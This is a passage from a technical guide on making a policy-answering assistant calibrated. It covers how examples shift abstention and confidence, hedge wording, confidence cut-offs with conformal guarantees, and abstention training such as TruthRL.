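| gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.0247 | 0.0237 |

Examples made the scores worse for all three models on TriviaQA and better for all three on GSM8K. Most of the changes are small. The largest, for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, is comparable to a typical gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 50 to 52 percentage points. The change for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA could easily be due to chance. With examples, Olmo scored worse on TriviaQA than a method that picks its confidence at random (0.2745).

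One possible explanation is that examples raised confidence on both sets. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A general rise in confidence would then worsen calibration on a hard set and improve it on an easy one. This fits with GSM8K being the easiest of the maths sets that Yang and colleagues used. But a Brier score doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell, so this explanation is still a guess.

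Older studies give some support to the idea that examples make models more confident whether or not they are right. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) found that adding the first few examples made LLaMA 7B more accurate but worse calibrated, and that calibration then improved as the number of examples approached eight. With larger models and more examples, a growing proportion of the wrong answers were confident.

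*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that more examples reduced the ordinary calibration error but not a stricter version that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The paper suggests that examples help on questions the model can answer but may also raise its confidence on those it can't. This is a reason for builders to track the average confidence of wrong answers separately, since improvement on the easy questions can hide a rise in that confidence.

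Examples might work better if they were about confidence. *REHEARSE* (2025) describes a game in which the model answers questions, states its confidence and receives a score that rewards honest probabilities. A written summary of its performance is then added to the prompt for later questions. An example of a good and a bad answer about gym allowances gives the model no such feedback, so there is little reason to expect it to make the model's stated percentages more accurate.

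### When many examples show "I don't know"

A set of examples also shows the model how common each kind of reply is. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) was an early study of how few-shot prompts bias models towards certain answers. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two such biases. Majority-label bias favours the label that appears most often in the examples, and recency bias favours the label that appears last. If most of the examples end in "I don't know", both the Bayesian account and majority-label bias imply that the model will say "I don't know" more often, even when the pages contain the answer.

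*BiasICL* (2025) gave image-reading models a fixed number of medical examples and varied how many were positive, for instance how many skin images showed a malignancy. The models predicted a positive result more often when more of the examples were positive, and the relationship was mostly close to linear.

The effect may depend on the model's existing bias. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied Llama 3.1 8B as a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. On one question set, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 86.0% when three of its four examples were acceptances and 58.0% when three were rejections. On a second set, people accepted 63.5%, while the judge accepted 83.0% with mostly acceptances as examples and 64.0% with mostly rejections.

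Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the bias only inflates scores. They think the judge already tends to accept answers, so examples of rejection first have to offset that tendency. The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, because they tested only one set of examples for each kind of imbalance, and the set with more acceptances also had a different mix of question types. In a separate part of the study, replacing one example changed the measured accuracy by up to 18 points. The result is still a good reason to balance the examples in a judge's prompt, including any real errors that a benefits team uses as examples.

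Two studies look at abstention directly. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote four prompts with ten examples each. The number of examples showing the reply "UNANSWERED" was zero, one, four or six. They also changed the instruction each time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the examples. But the paper classes the prompt with four such examples as high-refusal even though its instruction was to "make reasonable guesses", which suggests that the examples had some influence.

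Pan and colleagues tested whether models that refuse more are also better at refusing the questions they would get wrong. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it incorrectly. Across five models, the difference in refusal rate between the most and least cautious prompts averaged 98% of the mean rate, roughly equivalent to a rise from 25% to 75%. The Refusal Index changed by an average of only 18% of its mean, falling for two models and rising for three. The prompts therefore mostly changed how often models refused and did not consistently improve which questions they refused.

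*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a single example. Sinha and McDonald gave 13 models 614 questions about X-ray and scan reports, including 154 questions that the reports didn't answer. The models had to copy out the words that answered each question or mark it unanswerable. One prompt had two examples of answerable questions. Another added an example of an unanswerable question, about gallbladder stones in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed, with a reason for declining.

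After the researchers added that one example, 12 of the 13 models declined more of the answerable questions. Altogether, the models withdrew 272 answers to these questions. About three-quarters of the withdrawn answers had been good (scoring at least 0.5 for word overlap with the right answer), compared with about 83% of all answers to answerable questions when the prompt had no examples. The quality of the remaining answers hardly changed.

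In return, the models gave a net 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions, with most of that reduction coming from one model. If answers scoring under 0.5 count as wrong, the example removed about 204 right answers and 123 wrong ones (68 of the withdrawn answers plus the 55). The example is therefore worth including when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times the reward for a right one. It would be worth including at c = 9, even though it didn't make the models better at choosing which questions to decline. Most of the models would gain less than this pooled figure suggests.

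The extra example also made the prompt longer and always came last, so recency could explain part of the effect. The study had no version with a third answerable example in the same place.

In the study by Park and colleagues, answerable examples led models to recognise more of the unanswerable questions, so label frequency can't fully explain the effect of examples, and a builder can't predict the abstention rate just by counting labels. A reasonable start is to use equal numbers of examples that answer and examples that point out a gap, change their order between tests, and count how often the assistant declines questions it should have answered.

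### Whether examples reduce variety

The evidence that examples make a model's answers less varied is weaker than one might expect. If examples do have this effect, one possible cause is copy bias, which *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) describes as copying words from the examples instead of learning the task they illustrate. An assistant with this bias might repeat the opening of the gym answer in every reply.

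But examples can also increase variety. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked LLaMA models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for sentences from a small invented grammar. They gave the models between zero and ten examples drawn from the intended distribution. More examples usually brought the output closer to that distribution, though results still varied a lot depending on which examples the models received. When the examples are varied, a model can pick up their variety as well as their format.

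Examples often impose a fixed output format, which can also narrow the range of answers. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models to "Pick a word", four times each. The models gave 52 different words in ordinary chat but only 36 when asked to reply in JSON, a data format that software can read. The share of replies with the most common word, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64%.

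These figures describe the whole group of models, so they don't show that one assistant would repeat itself more. Parikh also divided the number of distinct answers by the number of samples within each model and category. Over all 31 prompts, this ratio fell only from 0.42 to 0.39, so JSON mainly pushed different models towards the same answers. A few models became more repetitive, including DeepSeek-V3.2, whose ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.42.

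The format could also change an answer without changing the range. Claude Fable 5 never chose "cerulean" when asked in chat to name a colour, but chose it every time in JSON. Replies in XML, another data format, narrowed the group's answers about as much as JSON did. Two other data formats had no clear overall effect, and plain square brackets slightly widened the range. All these prompts had many valid answers, so the study doesn't show whether JSON would change the answer to a policy question that the pages settle. Because format can affect answers, a builder should keep it the same when testing examples.

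An assistant's answers may also have lacked variety before anyone added examples. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), research has most consistently identified post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, as the main cause of narrow output. To measure the effect of examples, researchers should therefore compare the same model with and without them, because a comparison with human writing would attribute to the examples narrowing that training had already caused.

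None of these studies counts claims per answer with and without examples. Short example answers probably lead to short replies, and the gym answers are only two sentences long. An assistant that copied their length might tell a contractor about the six weeks, add a line about HR, and leave out the twelve-month condition. A good example answer that includes a condition, like the one in the second gym pair, would reduce this risk.

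### A test that separates the effects

None of the studies above measured range and certainty together for good and bad pairs in a searching agent. Gao and Das measured answer quality, and the confidence studies used ordinary examples. The idea that pairs would make such an agent's answers narrower or more certain is therefore an inference from the Bayesian account and related experiments.

A builder can test how examples affect answers by comparing five versions of the prompt. The versions with examples all use the same four questions and pages. The pages settle two of the questions but lack information needed to settle the other two, so the right replies are evenly split between definite answers and ones that acknowledge a gap.

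| Version | What the prompt contains | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Neutral text of the same length | The model's usual behaviour with a longer prompt |
| Good only | The four good answers, plus neutral text | The effect of showing good answers |
| Bad only | The four bad answers, labelled as bad, plus neutral text | Whether replies avoid the mistakes or copy them |
| Pairs | All eight answers, correctly labelled | What the bad answers add to the good ones |
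| Shuffled labels | All eight answers, with the labels swapped in half of the pairs | Whether the labels matter, or only the text |

To shuffle the labels, the builder should swap them on one question the page settles and one it doesn't, so that the model can't learn a consistent rule from them. If correct and shuffled labels have the same effect, the model is responding to the text of the answers, not to the judgement about which are better.

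The neutral text is necessary because even irrelevant words can change the range of answers. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, asked models 100 times for lists such as ten Hollywood actors. Putting a random word before the request raised the typical number of different names from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a new random word each time, so some of the variety may have come from the changing prompts, and the builder should keep the neutral text the same across repeated samples.

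The good and bad answers should also be about the same length, since models can learn to link labels with a text's length instead of its meaning (*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025).

Everything else should stay fixed, including the model, sampling settings, output format, confidence question and instruction about declining. The instruction about declining matters because just offering an "Unknown" option increased abstention in experiments by Ling and colleagues. Sampling also needs enough randomness for repeated answers to differ, or the test can't detect a loss of variety.

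The builder should test each question on two matched sets of pages, one that includes the twelve-month rule and one that omits it. With 50 questions, two sets of pages and ten samples each, every prompt needs 1,000 responses. Results can depend heavily on which examples the builder chooses, so it's worth writing three different sets of examples. This gives twelve prompts with examples and one without, or 13,000 responses. The builder should average the ten samples for each question before comparing prompts, because repeated answers to one question aren't independent evidence.

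For each prompt, the results should include:

- right answers, wrong answers, right declines and wrong declines
- the entropy of the conclusions, with and without declines
- supported and unsupported claims per answer
- how sure the wording sounds, as rated by someone who doesn't know which prompt produced it
- stated confidence minus accuracy, and the average confidence of wrong answers

Suppose the pairs raise correct declines from 60% to 80% of unanswerable questions, but also raise wrong declines from 5% to 15% of answerable ones. The d′ measure from the agent tests is then about 1.9 both before and after, so the assistant has become more likely to decline but no better at telling which questions the pages answer. If wrong declines had stayed at 5%, d′ would have risen to about 2.5, which would be evidence of better judgement.

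The builder should run these tests first with fixed passages, then again with the agent searching for itself. The examples could affect when the agent stops searching, and therefore which pages it finds. If the answers become narrower only in the second run, the builder should check the search log before concluding that the examples changed how the agent writes.

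## Wording partial answers and uncertainty

When an assistant can't settle a whole question, it can still answer the part that its search results cover, answer on a stated assumption, or hedge.

Suppose a contractor asks, "How much parental leave can I take, and how do I apply?" Here are four possible replies, with the evidence that would justify each.

| Type | Reply | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
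| Full answer | "Contractors can take six weeks of unpaid leave after twelve months here. Apply on the HR portal." | Current pages give the rule for contractors and explain how they apply |
| Partial answer | "Contractors can take six weeks of unpaid leave after twelve months here. I couldn't find how contractors apply, so please ask HR." | A current page gives the rule, but a second search found nothing on how contractors apply |
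| Stated assumption | "Assuming you work in the UK, you can take six weeks of unpaid leave after twelve months here. Apply on the HR portal." | Each country has its own rules, nearly all contractors work in the UK, and the UK pages settle both parts |
| Hedge | "You can probably take six weeks of unpaid leave after twelve months here. The rule is for 'contingent workers', and I couldn't confirm that this includes contractors. Please check with HR before you make plans." | The page seems to cover contractors but doesn't define the term, and HR has usually confirmed this reading in the past |

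A partial answer leaves the reader with one more step, but only for the missing part. It has to mention the gap, or the contractor may assume that there is no application to make. It also has to keep the twelve-month condition.

When an answer depends on a fact that the user knows and the assistant doesn't, the assistant can state an assumption and answer on that basis if one possibility is much likelier than the others. If two are about equally likely, it should ask the user. A user whose situation doesn't match the assumption may skim past it, so it should come first and be worded so that the user can easily tell it is false.

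A hedge leaves the reader with the most work, because they have to check the whole answer. "Probably" alone doesn't tell them what to check, so the example also gives the reason for its doubt. Under Mohammadi's rule, a wrong guess counts as wrong even if it was hedged.

### Whether models hedge when they are wrong

By default, models hedge too rarely for their wording to give readers much warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions to answer without search. They asked each question in full and again with its main subject removed, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

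The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore a reason for extra doubt, though unhedged answers were still wrong too often for the lack of a hedge to be much reassurance.

The researchers also used AUROC to measure how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.56. They hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so in about two-thirds of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer, neither had a hedge.

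When a question was missing its subject, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. The text search used for that count may have missed some unusual phrasings, but stated assumptions were clearly rare.

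Parts of the study's design probably made the models look more certain than they would elsewhere. The prompt asked for concise answers, which discourages caveats, and the scoring counted "likely" and "generally" as unhedged. The models also ran with little or no reasoning. Builders should check how often their own assistant hedges in its logs before relying on the 75% figure.

### What the public sees

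*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes similar problems in answers to questions that people might really ask. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. They scored the replies to 22 questions for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

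Many answers were accurate, but models sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Some of those regional answers would have been correct if they had stated their assumption by starting the sentence with "In England", and a reader in Scotland would then have known to look further.

In a handful of cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Someone who asks only once can't see this, because an answer that would change tomorrow can sound as certain as one that wouldn't. A benefits team can check for this by asking the assistant the same twenty or so questions every day and reading any answer whose conclusion changes even though the pages haven't.

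Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* covers another British test, in which the Open Data Institute compared 11 models' answers with official government information. The models rarely responded that they didn't know, and answered even when their replies were incomplete or wrong.

### How readers respond to a hedge

A hedge is useful only if it changes what the reader does. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people for each of three languages, all bilingual in that language and English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They couldn't see the answer, so they had to judge by the wording alone.

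People relied on strongly confident wording 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones, which makes ordinary unhedged errors especially worrying.

Hedges reduced reliance, but by less in Japanese, and the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, and so did GPT-4o when it answered in Japanese, which may be why readers discounted the hedges. A firm with staff in several countries therefore can't assume that a translated "probably" will warn readers as strongly. "I couldn't confirm that this includes contractors" should keep its meaning better in translation, because it states a fact about the evidence.

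Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would rely on a confident error by multiplying the reliance rate by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong. The estimates were 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The reliance and error rates come from different questions, and the models date from 2024, so the comparison between languages is more useful than either percentage.

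Hedging can also lead people to reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI and could accept or reject its turns. When the researchers hedged every wrong turn and no correct ones, acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, 31% of them landed on correct turns. Acceptance of those correct turns fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the hedged wrong turns fell only from 57% to 41%.

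For every 100 of these imperfect hedges, people would reject about 11 more wrong answers (69 × 0.158) and about 11 more right ones (31 × 0.37). That is worthwhile only if errors do serious harm. The study was small, and the changes with the model's own hedges weren't statistically significant, so these figures are rough. They do suggest that putting "please check with HR" on every reply would lead people to reject many good answers.

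An answer with citations still needs careful wording. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when the support is weak.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

The easiest method is to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on SimpleQA in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They trained a small model on people's ratings to score how confident each answer's wording sounded, then compared those scores with how often the answers were right. The gap in the table is the average difference between the two, in percentage points.

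| Model | AUROC: question alone | Told to hedge | Gap: question alone | Told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 54 | 20 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 61 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 70 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 | 72 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 47 | 47 |

The instruction helped four of these models a lot and GPT-5 hardly at all, so it's worth testing on the model the assistant uses. Some of the improvement in AUROC may come from extra declines, because AUROC counts a decline as zero confidence, while the gap excludes declines.

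Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge without an instruction. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions, used the agreement among them to choose one of five confidence levels, and trained the model on sentences worded to match that level. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the instruction. On SimpleQA, fine-tuning raised it only from 0.48 to 0.58, below the instruction's 0.66, and the gap narrowed only from 78 points to 76.

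People interpret hedges differently, which limits any method of this kind. The researchers note that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and kept only 12,762 after removing those outside the usual range for each level. Real readers' interpretations will probably vary more than the remaining ratings do.

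Another method, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, takes this disagreement into account. It rewrites a finished answer in four steps:

1. Estimate the model's confidence, for instance from how many of 20 sampled answers agree.
2. Correct that estimate using questions with known answers. If answers with 90% agreement are right only 60% of the time, the corrected confidence is about 60%.
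3. Look up hedges that readers interpret as roughly that confident, with a similar amount of disagreement between readers.
4. Have a model rewrite the answer using one of those hedges.

With agreement as the signal, the correction cut a version of the gap by 45% to 59% on three question sets and did better than a plain instruction to hedge. When Yeh and colleagues made the correction on one question set and used it on another, the average reduction was still at least 30%. But the "readers" were three small language models, which also rated the list of hedges and graded the results. The researchers checked these models against human ratings but didn't test whether the rewritten answers led people to make better decisions.

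Agreement among repeated answers is also a doubtful signal for policy questions, since twenty answers based on the same outdated page would all agree. A benefits team may do better with a few fixed phrases tied to evidence it can check, such as "The only page I found is from 2022." The team should choose these phrases after settling the examples in the prompt, since those examples can also change the confidence the assistant states.

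### Removing unsupported claims

A system can delete a doubtful claim instead of hedging it. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests this on an agent that could search up to three times. A model splits the finished answer into separate claims. For each passage, software then multiplies the passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim. The highest product becomes the claim's score, and the software deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off.

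The software calculates the cut-off from a set of answers whose claims a model has labelled as supported or unsupported. For each answer, it records the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the cut-off high enough to remove every unsupported claim from about the target share of answers. With 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, the formula gives ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the cut-off is the highest of the 30 scores. A single high-scoring unsupported claim then determines what the system deletes from every future answer. With 300 labelled answers, the cut-off would be the 286th score, which one unusual claim could hardly change.

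The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, per 100 questions. In the last column, c = 9 and any answer with an unsupported claim counts as wrong.

| | Fully supported answers | Answers with an unsupported claim | No answer left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 65.3 | 34.7 | 0 | −247 |
| Removal, 95% target | 15.4 | 1.9 | 82.8 | −1.5 |

Removing claims prevented nearly all the flawed answers, but it kept only 10.7% of the claims and left only 17 questions with any answer. The score was about the same as for declining every question. The method would score higher on the two other question sets, with about 19 on HotpotQA and 28 on TriviaQA. These figures are approximate because each set had only 60 questions and GPT-6 Luna judged the support for its own claims.

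The method counts an empty answer as fully supported, which can make this look much better in the headline rate. About 98% of the responses in the bottom row pass on that basis. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same pair, used a fixed search procedure with older models. It reports rates of 96% to 97% at the 95% target, but between 49% and 90% of its responses were empty.

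A lower target would delete less, but it wouldn't fix the scoring, because similarity mostly measures whether a claim and a passage share a topic. "All contractors can take six weeks" closely resembles the page with the twelve-month rule, so it could be kept while a true but oddly worded claim is deleted. A model that checks whether the passage supports each claim would suit policy pages better.

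Deleting a true claim can also make the rest of an answer false. If the system splits the leave rule into "Contractors can take six weeks" and "They need to have worked here for twelve months", it may keep the first and remove the second. The builder should have the model keep each rule and its conditions together as one claim. When the system removes something the user asked about, it should replace it with a note such as "I couldn't confirm how contractors apply", so that the user knows the answer is partial.

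## Withholding answers by threshold or by training

Even with instructions and examples, the model decides whether to abstain and may still guess. A builder who needs firmer control can let the model answer every question and have software withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. The builder can instead train the model to decline.

### Four confidence signals

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at matched coverage and scored answers in four ways. The last column of the table gives the share of withheld answers that were wrong, averaged over three small open models and three sets of factual questions.

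| Signal | How to get it | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average the log-probabilities the model gave to the words of its final answer | 59.5% |
| Self-rating | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" | 74.8% |
| Agreement | Sample ten more answers, group them by meaning and calculate the entropy | 84.6% |
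| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state, whether the answer is right | Not reported |

The published error rates imply that withholding answers at random would have scored about 55%, so token probability was barely better than chance. This may be because the models reasoned before they answered. The reasoning usually reaches an answer before the model writes its final one, so the words of the final answer have a probability near 1 whether or not they are right.

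The probe did about as well as agreement, with an average risk of 31.5% against 31.3% at the same coverage. Once trained, it takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that host commercial models rarely provide. Developers who use those models will mostly rely on agreement or self-rating.

None of these signals shows whether the retrieved pages support the answer, so a benefits assistant should combine one of them with a sufficiency label, as Joren and colleagues did.

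### Whether models act on their own confidence

Whether a model answers may already depend on something like these signals. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* with 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they converted to multiple choice with four options.

GPT-4o first answered the questions with no option to abstain and got 63.7% right. When given a fifth option that let it abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would skip far better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

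The opt-out removed 33.7 right answers and 22.9 wrong ones per hundred questions, or about 1.5 right answers for each wrong one. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt encouraged opting out with a warning that some might not.

The researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They calculated the difference between the model's average internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference, in varying amounts, from the model's activity on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions with no push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

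This is strong evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but calling that signal "confidence" may overstate what it is. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the pattern they added already included a leaning towards or away from abstention. The signal was also only weakly related to whether answers were right. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered when it answered a third of them, and on 53.7% when it answered 93%.

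In a final experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but they followed it loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The wording mattered a lot, since 13 of 20 paraphrases made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, while the other seven did not. A builder who wants a particular threshold should enforce it in software.

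### Choosing a cut-off

The builder chooses a cut-off by running the assistant on held-out questions, which have known answers and which nobody used to write the prompt or its examples. The table shows ten invented results, sorted by confidence. Each row gives the totals if the assistant answers that question and every question above it.

| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Risk | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 9 |
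|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% | 4 | **4** |
| 0.84 | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 3 | −5 |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 17% | 4 | −4 |
| 0.77 | Right | 70% | 14% | **5** | −3 |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 4 | −12 |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 90% | 33% | 3 | −21 |
| 0.40 | Right | 100% | 30% | 4 | −20 |

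With c = 9, the assistant should give only the first four answers, so the cut-off should be between 0.84 and 0.90, such as 0.87. With c = 1, it should give seven, and a cut-off of 0.70 would work. The scores only have to rank the answers usefully. The break-even rule requires a 90% chance of being right when c = 9, but a score of 0.90 may correspond to a very different chance, so the builder needs the results column.

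Ten answers are far too few to choose a real cut-off. If the answer at 0.84 had been right, the best cut-off for c = 9 would have dropped to about 0.70. Four right answers in a row are also weak evidence of high accuracy, because an assistant that is right half the time would get four in a row in about 6% of such tests. It takes 29 right answers in a row to rule out an accuracy below 90% with 95% confidence.

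A few hundred questions would be a reasonable start for choosing a cut-off. The builder should then check it on a second set, because when many cut-offs are tried on one set, the best score is partly due to luck.

### What a conformal cut-off guarantees

Conformal methods choose the cut-off with a counting rule that carries a statistical guarantee. The method for deleting unsupported claims in the previous section used one such rule, and a similar rule works for whole answers. Suppose the builder has n labelled questions and wants no more than a share α of future questions to receive a wrong answer. The rule is to take the lowest cut-off for which

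(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where W is the number of wrong answers that the cut-off lets through. With 300 questions and a target of 2%, W can be at most 5, because 6/301 is just under 2%. With the ten answers above, even a cut-off that lets no errors through gives 1/11, or 9%. No cut-off based on ten answers could guarantee 5%, so the assistant would have to withhold everything.

The reasoning is that a new question is equally likely to resemble any of the 300 old ones, and the extra 1 counts the new question as an error in advance. The system meets the target however bad the confidence score is, but with a bad score it does so by withholding nearly every answer. The score can come from any of the usual signals. For example, Kumaran and colleagues mention a conformal method by Yadkori and colleagues that uses agreement across samples.

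The guarantee depends on new questions coming from the same mix as the labelled ones, and on the labels being right. It no longer holds if the firm rewrites its leave policy or takes on a hundred contractors who ask different questions. It also applies only on average, so questions about contractors could go wrong much more than 2% of the time while questions about opening hours almost never do.

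This version of the rule limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the assistant answers 40% of all questions and gives a wrong answer to 2% of all questions, 5% of its answers are wrong.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest way to train abstention is to fine-tune the model on questions it can't answer, with "I don't know" as the target response. Wei, Yang and colleagues built one version as a baseline in *TruthRL* (2025), sampling 256 answers to each training question and changing the target to "I don't know" only if every sample was wrong.

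That test is very lenient. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 tries, and it then learns to answer that question. When the stakes are high, a builder would relabel every question that the model gets right less often than the break-even rate. Either way, the labels describe one version of one model, so the builder has to redo them when the model changes.

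The choice of training questions also affects how often a model abstains. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes an experiment on four small open models in which researchers replaced 2.5% of the fine-tuning responses with abstentions. The models abstained more when the researchers picked the examples by their estimated influence on abstention rather than at random. The paper also cites earlier evidence that abstention learned by fine-tuning carries over poorly to other subjects, so a team that trains a model on questions about leave should also test it on questions about pensions.

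### Preference pairs for the four situations

The four situations described earlier, in which the model and the passages each have the answer or lack it, need different training examples. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun and colleagues built 10,000 examples for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on two responses to the same input and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

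| Who has the answer | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Model only | The right answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers the passages led to |
| Passages only | The right answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers from memory; wrong answers despite the passages |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers with or without passages; the right answer |

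They started with a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages, and which never declined to answer. By their scoring, the new training reduced right answers from 46.2 to about 41.9 per hundred questions and wrong answers from 53.8 to about 22.1. It lost about 0.14 right answers for each wrong one it prevented, which is worthwhile at almost any penalty for wrong answers.

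But 38% of the resulting declines were mistakes, and the model became worse at using what it retrieved. Its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8% on questions where only the retrieved passages contained the answer, and nearly every question a benefits assistant can answer is of this kind.

The second row is also wrong for that assistant, which shouldn't answer from memory. Sun and colleagues tried a version that ignored the model's memory and declined whenever the passages lacked the answer. It recognised more of the questions that neither its memory nor the passages could answer (77.3%, up from 65.0%), but was right on only 41.7% of those that only the passages could answer. Including fewer "I don't know" examples in training improved the model's use of passages but made it decline less often. A builder would need to tune the share of these examples on the firm's own pages.

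### TruthRL's reward

Fine-tuning trains the model to copy a given response. Reinforcement learning has the model try several responses to each question, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the familiar scoring rule with c = 1.

Giving an abstention a reward of 0 matters because training compares responses within a group. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, and both earn −1, neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention earns 0, it beats the average, and training makes the model more likely to abstain.

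The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four question sets with retrieved passages, in percent.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

TruthRL gave 7.8 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the two-value reward, but 28.9 fewer wrong ones. It did far better than "I don't know" fine-tuning, after which the model still answered almost half the questions wrong. At c = 9, though, TruthRL would score about −125 per hundred questions, much worse than declining everything. Its reward favors answering whenever confidence is above 50%, so the low score isn't a failure of the training.

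The method also needs an answer key. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) points out that TruthRL and similar studies used tasks with checkable answers. Success on trivia is weak evidence that the method would work on questions without an answer key, such as whether an employee's circumstances count as "exceptional" under a leave policy.

### Comparing the two approaches at equal coverage

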